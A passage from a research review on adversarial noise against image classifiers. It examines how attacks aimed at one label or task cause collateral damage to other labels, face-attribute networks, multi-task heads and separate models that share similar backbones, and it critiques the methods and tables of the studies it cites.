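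An implication also works in only one direction. In a single network with 40 outputs, Rozsa and colleagues found that noise aimed at "goatee" changed the answer for "no beard" in more than 70% of cases, but that the reverse did not hold. This fits the fact that having a goatee implies having a beard, but not vice versa. Correlations and cosines are the same in both directions, so they can't explain the asymmetry unless the two outputs also differ in their margins or in how strongly they respond.

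When concepts are logically linked, it is debatable whether a changed answer counts as damage. Suppose noise stops a system from recognising a bicycle, and it also stops reporting "wheeled vehicle". The photograph still shows a wheeled vehicle, so for someone who uses the system to count vehicles, losing that correct answer is damage. Someone who reads all the answers together may see the change as consistent, since without a recognised bicycle there is no longer a basis for reporting a wheeled vehicle. The lost answer counts as collateral damage, but avoiding such damage does not guarantee that the answers make sense together.

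In an experiment on handwritten digits, Belavadi and colleagues attacked the classifiers for "even" and "five or more" while protecting the one for "zero". If the attack fully succeeded on an image of a zero, the classifiers would answer "zero", "odd" and "five or more", which no digit satisfies. The zero classifier would be unharmed by the standard of accuracy, even though its answer would contradict the other two. A study could cover both standards by reporting both accuracy against the true labels and the share of images with an impossible combination of answers.

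### Attacks on classifiers with many labels

In a classifier that picks one label per image, turning one label off turns another on. In a multi-label classifier, each label has its own boundary, so noise aimed at one label may change none, some or all of the others. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a person with a bicycle. Noise aimed at "bicycle" also turned off "person" once the noise budget passed 0.125, but "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" stayed on until the budget reached 0.2. "Person", which has only a statistical link to "bicycle", therefore turned off before the two labels that have a logical link to it. This is a single image, and "person" may have had a smaller margin, but the result suggests that a network can learn which labels occur together without learning the rules that connect them.

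Their remedy is to change linked labels together. They use WordNet, a database of word meanings, to build a knowledge graph in which each general label is the parent of more specific ones. Starting from the label to be turned off, the method moves down the graph and also turns off each child that is on, unless the child has another parent that is on. It then moves up and turns off each parent, unless the parent has another child that is on. For example, turning off "bicycle" also turns off "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" when the bicycle is the only vehicle in the picture, but not when there is also a car.

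*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* compares four attacks that differ in which labels they try to change and whether they try to hold the rest fixed. For a classifier designed to learn relations between labels, nearly every attack changed the labels it was meant to change. The table gives the share of these successes that left a contradiction somewhere in the graph, on two collections of photographs:

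| Labels to change | Other labels | Pascal-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Free to change | 71.9% | 95.2% |
| Target only | Held fixed | 94.9% | 84.2% |
| Target and linked labels | Free to change | 45.0% | 84.3% |
| Target and linked labels | Held fixed | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows the conflict between accuracy and consistency. An attack that changes only its target does no collateral damage, but it usually leaves a contradiction. In the third row, the attack already handles the labels linked to its target, so the contradictions must come from side effects elsewhere or from linked labels that noise disturbed in another part of the graph. A weakness of the method's definition of consistency is that it requires every general label that is on to have at least one specific label on beneath it. A photograph of a tractor would break this rule if the list had "vehicle" but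 no "tractor".

The same work tested a simpler classifier that does not explicitly learn relations between labels. When the attack aimed only at its target and left the other labels free, contradictions were less common for this classifier, at 42.6% on Pascal-VOC and 79.5% on NUS-WIDE. This is consistent with learned correlations helping noise to spread. But the two networks differ in other ways, and a contradiction can also arise because a linked label failed to change.

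The two-feature model shows why it is hard to attack one label while holding a correlated label fixed. When the two labels agree, attacking the first means pushing against w₁, and protecting the second means pushing along w₂. With ρ = 0.6 and σ² = 1, these directions have a cosine of −0.645, so each push partly undoes the other. When the labels disagree, the cosine is +0.645 and each push helps the other. Mahmood and Elhamifar report that the two gradients are often strongly opposed in real multi-label networks, and suggest that the networks have learned spurious correlations between labels. But the gradients would also be opposed if the labels shared low-level features for some other reason, so the opposition alone does not show that correlation is the cause.

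In 2025 the same researchers, Mahmood and Elhamifar, measured how much an attack weakens when it must also hold the other labels fixed. In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, they computed universal noise, a single pattern that works on many images. They aimed it at one label at a time, using 25 labels from NUS-WIDE, and penalised changes to the other labels. At their usual setting, the noise changed the target label in 98.9% of images and flipped 6.17% of the other 24 labels, or about one and a half unintended changes per image. Doubling the penalty's weight from its lowest tested value cut the unintended flips from 6.50% to 4.40%, but also cut the success rate from 99.1% to 93.1%.

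Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute this trade-off to correlation between labels. The result fits that explanation, since protecting a perpendicular linear classifier from L2 noise would involve no trade-off. But they used an L∞ limit, under which even nearly perpendicular classifiers can conflict, and they did not compare correlated labels with uncorrelated ones. Correlation can also help an attacker who wants to change several related labels. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, by Ma, Zheng and colleagues, presents a method that uses it to reduce the noise an attack needs.

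### Does the damage follow the measured correlation?

The closest thing to a direct test is *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, by Van Thiel at Delft University of Technology. Van Thiel attacked each label of a multi-label classifier in turn on 100 images and recorded the average change in the classifier's confidence in every other label. He then compared the resulting grid with a grid of how often the labels occurred together in the training data. For Query2Label, a network trained on 80 kinds of everyday object, the two grids looked alike. When an attack turned a label on, confidence tended to rise in the labels that often accompanied it, and when an attack turned the label off, confidence in those labels tended to fall. Images from a different collection gave much the same grid, so the links came from the network and not from the particular test images.

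This supports the proxy explanation, but van Thiel compared the grids by eye and gave no coefficient for the match. Label frequency could also explain some of the match. He found that labels common in the training data received higher confidence even when they were absent from the image, and in three of four cases, higher confidence made an absent label easier to turn on. A common label occurs alongside many others and is also closer to its threshold, so it could react strongly to attacks on many labels without serving as evidence for any of them. Comparing labels of similar frequency would be a firmer test.

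Van Thiel's other results suggest that the effect is often weak. He designed an attack that picks a group of labels likely to flip together, and tested whether using their correlations helped. It helped significantly in only one of five combinations of network and dataset, the one just described, where it raised the number of flipped labels at one budget from 30.9 to 33.7 out of 80. He attributes the lack of benefit in the other four to weak learned correlations, and notes that two of the datasets have few labels that occur together.

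Attacks can also make a classifier's answers more correlated. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that labels became more correlated after a PGD attack on a network that detects several diseases in chest X-rays. "Infiltration" appeared in the network's answers 38,000 times before the attack and 210,000 times after it. However, an attack that turns on many labels at once will make them appear together whether or not the network had learned any link between them.

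None of these studies plots collateral damage against a measured correlation between labels, and none retrains classifiers on data without the correlation. Retraining would be the more informative experiment. Researchers could choose training photographs so that all four combinations of two labels were equally common, train a new pair of classifiers, and compare them with a pair trained on the original data. In the two-feature model, removing the correlation from the training data eliminates the damage on any test set but lowers accuracy on the original images by 2.4 points. Removing it only from the test data eliminates the accuracy drop caused by the noise but leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. If collateral damage persisted in real classifiers trained on the rebalanced photographs, something other than the correlation between those two labels would have to be causing it.

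## How much damage has been measured between classifiers of the same faces?

Two groups of researchers have measured how noise aimed at one classifier affects others on CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, such as "goatee", "young" and "wearing hat". Their results seem to disagree. Rozsa and colleagues found that noise aimed at one attribute's network usually didn't change the other networks' answers. In the main experiments by Belavadi and colleagues, every classifier that wasn't attacked lost accuracy, and some became no more accurate than guessing.

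### The smallest noise that changes one answer

The 40 separate networks that Rozsa and colleagues trained all had the same 16-layer design. An earlier version of the work, *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2016), states that the networks were not pretrained, so they did not start with features learned by a common network. On average, the networks were wrong on 9.20% of answers. Always giving the more common answer would have been wrong on only 19.96%, because many of the attributes are rare.

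The researchers picked 1,000 photographs at random from the training set. For each photograph and network, they computed one gradient and moved the pixels along it, doubling the step each time until the network's prediction changed. They then searched between the last two step sizes for the smallest noise that still changed the prediction. An altered photograph counted only if it scored at least 0.95 on a measure of visual similarity to the original, which aligns the two images and compares their structure. They then gave the altered photographs to the other networks and recorded how often those networks' predictions changed.

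Most of the noise aimed at one classifier did not change the other classifiers' answers. The main exceptions involved related attributes. Of the photographs altered to change the answer for "goatee", 26% also changed the answer for "no beard", and noise aimed at "chubby", "double chin", "pale skin" or "young" changed some answers for "attractive".

These rates describe only the photographs on which faint noise was enough to fool the targeted network. The method found no such noise for "wearing hat" or "wearing earrings", so the experiment can't show how noise aimed at those two attributes would affect the other networks.

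Noise affected the networks for other attributes more when the researchers computed it on networks trained for only two passes through the data, then tested it on the finished networks. About half the photographs altered to fool the early "pale skin" network changed the finished "heavy makeup" network's output. Early in training, the networks may rely on broad cues that many attributes share, such as skin tone, but it may also be that fooling the early networks required larger noise.

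### One network for all forty attributes

Rozsa and colleagues repeated the test on MOON, their single network with 40 outputs. Its average error was 9.06%, about the same as that of the separate networks. But noise aimed at one attribute changed the answers for related attributes much more often. Noise aimed at "mustache", "sideburns" or "goatee" changed the answer for "no beard" in more than 70% of cases, while noise aimed at "no beard" again did not have the same effect on those three. "Attractive" changed in more than half of cases when the target was "blurry", "chubby", "double chin", "receding hairline" or "young". "Big nose" often changed along with "bald", "grey hair" and other signs of age or weight.

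Some effects between attributes went in only one direction. Noise aimed at "bald" often changed the prediction for "big nose", but no noise aimed at another attribute changed the prediction for "bald". Few of the people photographed are bald, so the network may predict "not bald" by a wide margin.

The loss used to compute this noise includes a term that penalises changes to the other 39 scores. The term and its gradient are both zero at the original photograph, where no score has changed yet. The single-gradient version of the attack uses only the gradient at that point, so the term did not protect the other attributes.

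Two findings suggest that the noise did more than make the faces harder to read. It changed related attributes while leaving unrelated ones alone. A slower version of the attack, which recomputed the gradient after every small step, changed related attributes more often even though its noise was fainter. The comparison between versions is imperfect because the slower one succeeded on 73.8% of correct answers and the faster one on 44.0%, so the two sets of altered photographs differ. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that joint training taught the network the correlations between attributes much better than separate training did.

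### Noise with a fixed budget

Belavadi and colleagues ran their PGD attacks for all 200 steps, even after the attacked classifier's output had changed, with noise of up to 4 in L2 norm or 0.3 in L∞ norm. They tested the 993 CelebA photographs and another 1,000 from UTKFace, a second collection of faces. They trained classifiers on UTKFace for gender, age (over 30 or not) and ethnicity (white or not).

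The first table gives the percentage of correct answers on CelebA when the noise included no protection for the other classifiers:

| Attack | Aimed at | Gender | Glasses | Age | Pretty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.8 | 98.7 | 85.7 | 81.8 |
| PGD, L2 | Gender | 3.7 | 88.4 | 64.1 | 59.6 |
| PGD, L2 | Glasses | 82.2 | 3.6 | 64.3 | 65.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Gender | 5.7 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
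| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Glasses | 55.0 | 3.6 | 31.4 | 30.9 |
| PGD, L∞ | Gender | 0.0 | 50.5 | 40.8 | 35.7 |
| PGD, L∞ | Glasses | 51.9 | 0.2 | 43.2 | 68.1 |

The UTKFace results include DeepFool, a method that looks for a small change that just crosses the attacked classifier's boundary:

| Attack | Aimed at | Gender | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| PGD, L2 | Gender | 33.8 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
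| PGD, L2 | Age | 80.4 | 40.3 | 79.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Gender | 0.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | Age | 50.0 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| DeepFool, L2 | Gender | 82.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| DeepFool, L2 | Age | 84.7 | 85.1 | 87.7 |
| PGD, L∞ | Gender | 7.0 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| PGD, L∞ | Age | 50.2 | 30.0 | 58.7 |

According to the study's table, the L2 attack on the gender classifier left age accuracy on UTKFace at 82.7%. The study's text mistakenly gives 40.3%, which the table lists as the result of attacking the age classifier itself. The mistake makes the damage to the age classifier from the gender attack look about four times as large as it was.

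L∞ noise did much more damage than L2 noise. L∞ noise aimed at the age classifier cut gender accuracy from 99% to 50.2%, about the same as always answering "man" if the test set has equal numbers of men and women.

### Were some classifiers giving the same answer every time?

Three different L∞ attacks each left the CelebA "pretty" classifier with exactly 677 correct answers out of 993, or 68.18%. The simplest explanation is that the classifier gave the same answer to every photograph, and that this answer was right for 677 of them. If so, the test set was not balanced for this concept, although Belavadi and colleagues describe their test images as equally distributed in each class.

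A classifier that always gives the same answer can score well above or below 50% on an unbalanced set. This could also explain the age classifier's scores of about 41% and 43% under L∞ noise, which are too low for random guessing, if the set was unbalanced for age as well. Reporting accuracy separately for each true label would show whether the classifier was giving a constant answer, because it would then score 100% on one label and 0% on the other.

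A glasses classifier from the same study, built with adversarial training, is a clearer example. It scored 93.04% on its validation photographs, 6.96% on attacked ones and 50.35% on the 993 test photographs. The researchers call its accuracy unstable, but the first two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if it gave one answer to every clean photograph and the other answer to every attacked one. It may never have learned to recognise glasses, and the 93.04% may only reflect how few people in the validation photographs wear them.

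### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' different measures don't explain the gap. Rozsa and colleagues report flip rates, while Belavadi and colleagues report accuracy, which sets limits on the flip rate. Their ethnicity classifier was right on every UTKFace photograph before the attack, so its flip rate equals the accuracy it lost, which was about 20% under L2 noise and 41% under L∞ noise. For their gender classifier on CelebA, the flip rate was between 11.6% and 24.1% under L2 noise aimed at the glasses classifier. Most of the rates between Rozsa and colleagues' separate networks were much lower, even though gender and glasses aren't obviously linked the way goatees and beards are.

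The stopping rule probably matters more. Noise well beyond the minimum needed to flip the targeted classifier's answer can also flip a second classifier's answer, even when the two are only weakly aligned. An experiment that stops as soon as the target's answer flips could therefore find no damage to other classifiers, while one that always adds a large amount of noise could find a great deal.

A preliminary comparison by Belavadi and colleagues provides some evidence for this. In that comparison, an L∞ PGD attack left the glasses classifier with 21.75% accuracy and the gender classifier with 86%. In the main experiment, a stronger L∞ PGD attack left them with 0.2% and 51.86%. The Carlini–Wagner results differed even more. In the preliminary comparison, the attack left glasses accuracy at 93.76% and did not reduce the accuracy of any other classifier. In the main experiment, it cut glasses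 accuracy to 3.63% and the accuracy of the other three classifiers to between 31% and 55%. The classifiers' accuracy on unaltered photographs also differs slightly between the two comparisons, so something besides the attack settings may have changed.

Noise size is harder to compare, because Rozsa and colleagues do not report a norm. They had to magnify the noise by a factor of 10 in one set of illustrations and 50 in another to make it visible. Belavadi and colleagues' L∞ budget allows plainly visible changes, while their L2 budget would change each value by fewer than three levels out of 255 if spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. Noise size could therefore easily explain the L∞ damage, but is a less obvious explanation for the L2 damage.

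The networks' starting points may explain some of the remaining difference. Belavadi and colleagues' classifiers started from the same pretrained network, while those of Rozsa and colleagues did not. Recent attack research treats a shared starting point as a weakness. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes attackers who have only a public pretrained network and use noise designed to fool any model built on it, even after further training. But those attackers deliberately target the part the models share, and an attack on a finished gender classifier might disturb that part less.

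Several smaller differences would also lower the rates that Rozsa and colleagues found:

- They used photographs that the networks had seen in training, on which margins tend to be larger.
- Many of their attributes are rare, and a classifier that nearly always answers "no" may be hard to change by accident.
- They tested the spread of noise only on networks trained with a squared-error loss. Networks trained with the more common softmax loss were easier to fool, with faint noise changing 57.2% of correct answers instead of 36.6%.

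An experiment could separate most of these causes by testing one set of classifiers with gradually increasing noise and recording every classifier's answer at each noise size. The results would show the damage to the other classifiers both when the attacked classifier first fails and at any larger noise size.

### How much of the damage depends on the target?

Neither study tested random noise of the same size. This matters less for Rozsa and colleagues, because their noise left most other attributes unaffected and so can't have made the faces generally unreadable. For Belavadi and colleagues, a partial substitute is to check whether the noise damages a third classifier equally whichever classifier is the target, as it did in some of the L∞ attacks.

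L2 PGD also often did nearly equal damage to a classifier whichever other classifier it targeted. The age classifier on CelebA scored about 64% whether the noise targeted gender or glasses, and the ethnicity classifier on UTKFace scored about 80% whether it targeted gender or age. Belavadi and colleagues also trained an age classifier with three age groups instead of two. Under attack, this classifier scored 8.2%, compared with 40.3% for the two-group classifier, but the same noise affected the gender and ethnicity classifiers almost exactly as much as noise aimed at the two-group classifier did. Gender accuracy was 81.1% instead of 80.4%, and ethnicity accuracy was 79.3% instead of 79.2%.

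The DeepFool results are stranger. The attack largely failed, and the attacked classifier still labelled more than 82% of photographs correctly. When the attack targeted the age classifier, that classifier's accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points, but the gender classifier's fell by 14.3. The ethnicity classifier's accuracy was 87.6% or 87.7% across both targets and both norms. Noise computed for different targets and norms would be unlikely to produce such similar results.

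One possible explanation is that the attack software changed the photographs in some other way, such as by rescaling or clipping their pixel values. Running the software with a budget of zero would test this. If the explanation is right, about 12 of the 20 points that the ethnicity classifier lost under L2 PGD might not come from adversarial noise. The problem can't affect every result, though, since the weak Carlini–Wagner attack on CelebA left the accuracy of the age and "pretty" classifiers exactly unchanged.

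Other results do depend on which classifier the noise targeted. Under L∞ PGD, the "pretty" classifier scored 35.65% when the noise targeted gender and 68.08% when it targeted glasses. If 677 of the photographs have the same label, the gender noise pushed most answers towards the less common label, and the glasses noise pushed nearly all of them towards the more common one. A general loss of detail would not easily produce these opposite shifts.

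Random noise of the same size as the L2 attacks would probably have done little, because *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) notes that classifiers' predictions usually don't change under ordinary noise or JPEG compression. That assumption is less safe for L∞ noise of 0.3, which is large enough to hide fine detail whatever its pattern. The L∞ results are therefore weak evidence that attacks on one concept spread to others, even though they include the largest drops.

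### Maps of the pixels a classifier relies on

Belavadi and colleagues made their maps of Shapley values by comparing a photograph with several reference images. For each pixel, they averaged the gradient of the classifier's score and multiplied it by the difference between the photograph and the reference. Bright pixels contributed most to the score for the correct answer.

After a PGD attack on gender, bright areas vanished from the glasses classifier's maps. The researchers conclude that the noise masked the features that the classifier needs. On UTKFace, L∞ noise covered the whole face and the map showed no meaningful pattern.

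The maps are good evidence that noise aimed at gender changed how the glasses classifier processed these photographs, but weaker evidence about why. For a linear classifier, a pixel's value on the map is its weight times its difference from the reference, and these values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the reference's. Noise that lowers the photograph's score must therefore lower the map's total, whatever the mechanism. In a deep network, the noise can also change the gradient, so a pixel can go dark on the map even if it barely changed in the photograph.

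The glasses classifier was still right on 88.42% of photographs after the L2 attack on gender, which is another reason to interpret the maps cautiously. If the bright areas typically disappeared, the classifier must usually have been right without them, so they were less important than they appear in the maps. If they disappeared only in the photographs it got wrong, the published examples aren't typical. Comparing average maps for the photographs it got right and wrong, along with maps made after adding random noise, would show which is true.

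### Measurements since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment on real faces. In the closest one, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) studied systems that first recognise an image's attributes and then use them to determine its class. They trained a separate small network for each attribute and attacked one attribute at a time.

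On traffic signs, L∞ PGD noise with a budget of 0.11 aimed at any one attribute significantly reduced accuracy on the others. Chen and Zhao call this "attack propagation" and suggest it comes from correlations in the training data. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in their collection is white, so a network can use shape to recognise colour. Noise aimed at one network can therefore reduce another's accuracy at about a third of Belavadi and colleagues' L∞ budget, at least when the attributes are strongly linked.

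Their test on faces is less direct. They used an image generator to make CelebA faces with chosen combinations of eight attributes, such as hair colour. Each combination formed a group that the system had to identify, and any two groups differed in at least four attributes. They report how often the system identified the right group, but not how often each attribute that wasn't attacked changed. Group accuracy stayed high even under large noise budgets, which would be surprising if noise aimed at one attribute regularly changed several others. However, the generated attributes may be unusually clear, which would make correlated cues of little use to the networks.

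*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trained separate CelebA networks for "young", "attractive", "male" and "smiling", and used a face generator to make realistic changes that altered each network's answer. Faces that the "attractive" network scored higher tended to look less overweight and have slimmer noses, while facial hair made the "male" network more likely to answer yes. The link between weight and attractiveness fits Rozsa and colleagues' finding that noise aimed at "chubby" or "double chin" often changes "attractive". But these changes are visible, and a network could respond to them without being affected by faint noise aimed at the same features.

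## Does the damage depend on sharing a network?

Rozsa and colleagues found that noise aimed at one face attribute affected the others more when a single network recognised all forty attributes than when each attribute had its own network. In a multi-task network, which has several outputs, each output section (or head) reads features from the same backbone.

### How a common backbone spreads noise

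An attacker computes the noise by working backwards from the attacked head's loss to the features, and then from the features to the pixels. The second step runs through the same backbone whichever head is attacked. A backbone responds far more strongly to some changes in the image than to others, so noise aimed at any head tends to use the changes that the backbone amplifies most.

Suppose two heads share a backbone with two features. One pattern of pixel changes moves the first feature by 10 units, and a separate pattern of the same size moves the second by 1 unit. One head has the weights (1, 1) and the other has (1, −1). These weights are perpendicular, but the heads' gradients with respect to the pixels are nearly parallel. In terms of the two pixel patterns, the gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Noise aimed at either head works almost entirely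 through the first feature, which both heads use.

When heads share a backbone, noise aimed at one is likely to change the others' outputs a lot, but if a head has only two possible answers, the change can correct an error as well as cause one. Noise is much less likely to help a head that has to label every pixel or estimate a distance, because far more of its possible outputs are wrong than right.

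Separate networks have separate backbones, which may amplify different changes to the input. If both amplify the same changes, noise aimed at one network should affect the other much as it affects classifiers that share a network.

### Attacks on one task at a time

Guo and colleagues measured this spread as a baseline for their selective attack. They used one network for three tasks on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor photographs. They attacked each task in turn with ordinary PGD, without trying to protect the other two.

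The first task, segmentation, labels every pixel with a category such as "wall". Its score, mIoU, takes the region the network assigned to a category and the true region, divides the area where they overlap by the total area they cover, and averages the result over the categories. A perfect score is 100. The second task estimates depth, and its score is the average error. The third estimates which way each surface faces, and its score is the average angle between the estimated and true directions. The table gives the results for an L∞ budget of 4/255:

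| Attack aimed at | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Surface angle error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.56 | 40.57 | 23.41 |
| Segmentation | 17.04 | 63.80 | 30.97 |
| Depth | 24.15 | 167.40 | 34.39 |
| Surface direction | 28.88 | 71.44 | 53.88 |

Every attack harmed every task, and the losses were large for such faint noise. Noise aimed at segmentation raised the depth error by 57%. Noise aimed at surface direction lowered the segmentation score by 17.68 points, 60% of the drop a direct attack caused.

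Attacks on other tasks seem to harm segmentation most, but the scores aren't strictly comparable. Segmentation's mIoU can't fall below zero, while depth error can keep growing. A direct attack on depth can therefore raise the error so much that the effect of attacks on other tasks looks small by comparison.

On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the network's tasks were segmentation, part segmentation (which divides objects into their parts), and disparity, which can be used to calculate distance. At the same budget, noise aimed at disparity cut the segmentation mIoU from 54.20 to 25.82, not far above the 20.48 left by a direct attack. With the budget doubled, noise aimed at disparity cut the part segmentation mIoU to 14.18, slightly worse than the 14.65 left by noise aimed at part segmentation itself. This is possible because PGD raises the loss, and the noise that raises the loss most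 doesn't always lower the mIoU most.

Guo and colleagues also attacked networks that had gone through adversarial training. On NYUv2, at a budget of 4/255, a direct attack raised the depth error of these networks to only 63.36, compared with 167.40 without the training. Noise aimed at segmentation still raised it to 59.42, almost as high as without the training. Adversarial training therefore appears to have removed most of the direct damage but little of the collateral damage, though the baseline is questionable. The study lists identical scores on unaltered images for the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks, although adversarial training usually makes those scores worse. If the trained network's depth error was already well above 40.57 before any attack, the training itself caused part of the apparent collateral damage.

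Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested a network for a car's fisheye cameras, with one backbone and four heads. They attacked one head at a time on 100 images. The table shows the results when they used the network's gradients and aimed for any wrong output. Distance error is the difference from the network's original estimate, and the other columns show the percentage change in each task's score:

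| Attack aimed at | Distance error | Segmentation | Motion | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.126 | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | 0.032 | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion | 0.018 | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Object detection | 0.012 | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |

Noise aimed at segmentation harmed object detection almost as much as noise aimed at detection did, but noise aimed at detection barely affected segmentation. Motion was the task least affected by attacks on the others. Sobh and colleagues say this is because the motion head compares two video frames and they altered only one.

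The detection result may reflect the detection head more than the shared backbone. When Sobh and colleagues slightly blurred unattacked images, the detection score fell by 34.3%, compared with 4.4% for segmentation. A head that depends so heavily on fine detail could lose accuracy under almost any noise.

Neither study trained separate networks for the same tasks, so neither can show how much of the damage comes from sharing a network. Rozsa and colleagues' comparison on faces remains the most direct evidence.

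### Does learning several tasks protect a network?

Sharing a backbone could also have a benefit, if learning several tasks makes a network harder to fool in the first place. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that it does. Their theory covers an attacker who wants to harm all the tasks at once and so raises their average loss. If the tasks' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, and small noise then has less effect on it. For M tasks whose gradients have equal typical lengths and a correlation of c between any two, the theorem makes the network's vulnerability proportional to

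√( (1 + (M − 1)c) / M )

With four unrelated tasks, the attack is half as effective as it would be on a single task. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, it is 0.79 times as effective, and with a correlation of 1 it is just as effective.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who targets only one task, because that attacker uses a single gradient, which no other gradient can cancel. But collateral damage from small L2 noise also depends on how closely the tasks' gradients align, so a network whose tasks have unrelated gradients would be hard to attack on all tasks at once and would also suffer little collateral damage. The large collateral damage in Guo and colleagues' network suggests that the gradients of real tasks are often far from unrelated, though the L∞ noise they used can damage other tasks even when the gradients are nearly perpendicular.

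Mao and colleagues tested attacks on single tasks using Taskonomy, another collection of indoor scenes. They trained 110 networks, each on one of 11 main tasks with one of the other ten as an auxiliary task. They attacked the main task with L∞ noise of 4/255 and compared each network with one trained only on the main task. The auxiliary task helped in 90 of the 110 cases, and the average improvement was 10.23%.

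The benefit of learning a second task was small compared with the remaining damage. On Cityscapes, a strong PGD attack cut the score of a network trained only for segmentation from 48.58 to 10.15, and that of a network also trained to reconstruct its input image from 49.61 to 11.22.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on a larger scale, with 935 combinations of tasks from the same collection. They confirmed the benefit for L2 noise but found no reliable benefit for L∞ noise, for budgets above 4/255 or for larger networks. With the larger ResNet50 and ResNet152 backbones, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than networks trained on that task alone.

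They conclude that which tasks a network learns matters more than how many. Adding segmentation, for instance, accounted for most of the rise in vulnerability in the combinations they plotted. Their figures are more mixed than their summary, which states that single-task networks were no more vulnerable than multi-task ones under L∞ noise. Attacking a network trained only to estimate surface direction increased its error by 10.82 times the original error. When the network also learned any one of four auxiliary tasks, the increase was between 7.43 and 9.48 times. The segmentation network became slightly more vulnerable with every auxiliary task.

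The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Mao and colleagues attacked single tasks with a budget of 4/255. Ghamizi and colleagues used a standard budget of 8/255 and found the benefit unreliable only above 4/255. Mao and colleagues also gave the auxiliary task at most a tenth of the main task's weight in training, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues began with equal weights. When Ghamizi and colleagues adjusted the weights, their networks resisted ordinary PGD better, but this advantage disappeared under stronger attacks that adapt as they run.

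Both studies measured performance on the attacked task but not the attack's effect on the other tasks. A shared network could therefore have the extra robustness that Mao and colleagues describe, while an attack on one of its tasks still did more damage to the others than it would if each task had its own network.

### Separate networks with similar backbones

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, provide the fullest measurements of how noise aimed at one network affects separate networks that do different tasks. To develop a way of spotting attacks, they took eleven existing models, all fine-tuned on the BDD100k driving dataset. Six were object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and five were instance segmenters, which trace its outline. They attacked each model on 1,000 images, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255,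 and gave the altered images to all eleven.

Their score, mean average precision (mAP), rises when a model finds more of the objects, places them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. It has a maximum of 100. Noise aimed at a detector called Faster R-CNN, with a ResNet50 backbone, cut that detector's mAP from 30.2 to 0.18. The table shows what the same noise did to the other ten models. ResNet101 is a deeper version of ResNet50, while Swin and PVT are transformers, which process images in a different way:

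| Non-attacked model | Task | Backbone | mAP before | mAP after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 92% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 92% |
| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet50 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 75% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet101 | 29.2 | 7.7 | 74% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 80% |
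| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet101 | 20.7 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 47% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 57% |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 55% |

The drop in score varies greatly with the backbone but hardly at all with the task. A segmenter with the same type of backbone as the attacked detector lost almost all of its score, while a detector of the same design but with a Swin backbone kept more than half. Running each task on its own network is therefore not enough to protect the others from noise aimed at one.

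The damage to a given model depended heavily on which model the noise targeted, so image degradation alone can't explain this pattern. The ResNet50 version of Faster R-CNN lost 99% of its score to noise aimed at the ResNet50 version of RetinaNet, but only 39% to noise aimed at the Swin detector. Degradation could account for some of that 39%, but Chen and colleagues did not test this with random noise.

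The task mattered more when the target was a segmenter. Noise aimed at the ResNet50 version of Mask R-CNN lowered the scores of the two ResNet50 detectors by 71% and 75%, and those of the two segmenters with the deeper ResNet101 backbone by 79%. The noise therefore did slightly more harm to models with the same task and a similar backbone than to models with the same backbone and a different task. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the backbone matters more than the task holds for most of their results, but not all.

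They also varied the noise budget for one pair of models, again attacking the ResNet50 detector:

| L∞ budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked detector (Faster R-CNN) | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |
| Non-attacked segmenter (Mask R-CNN) | 19.8 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

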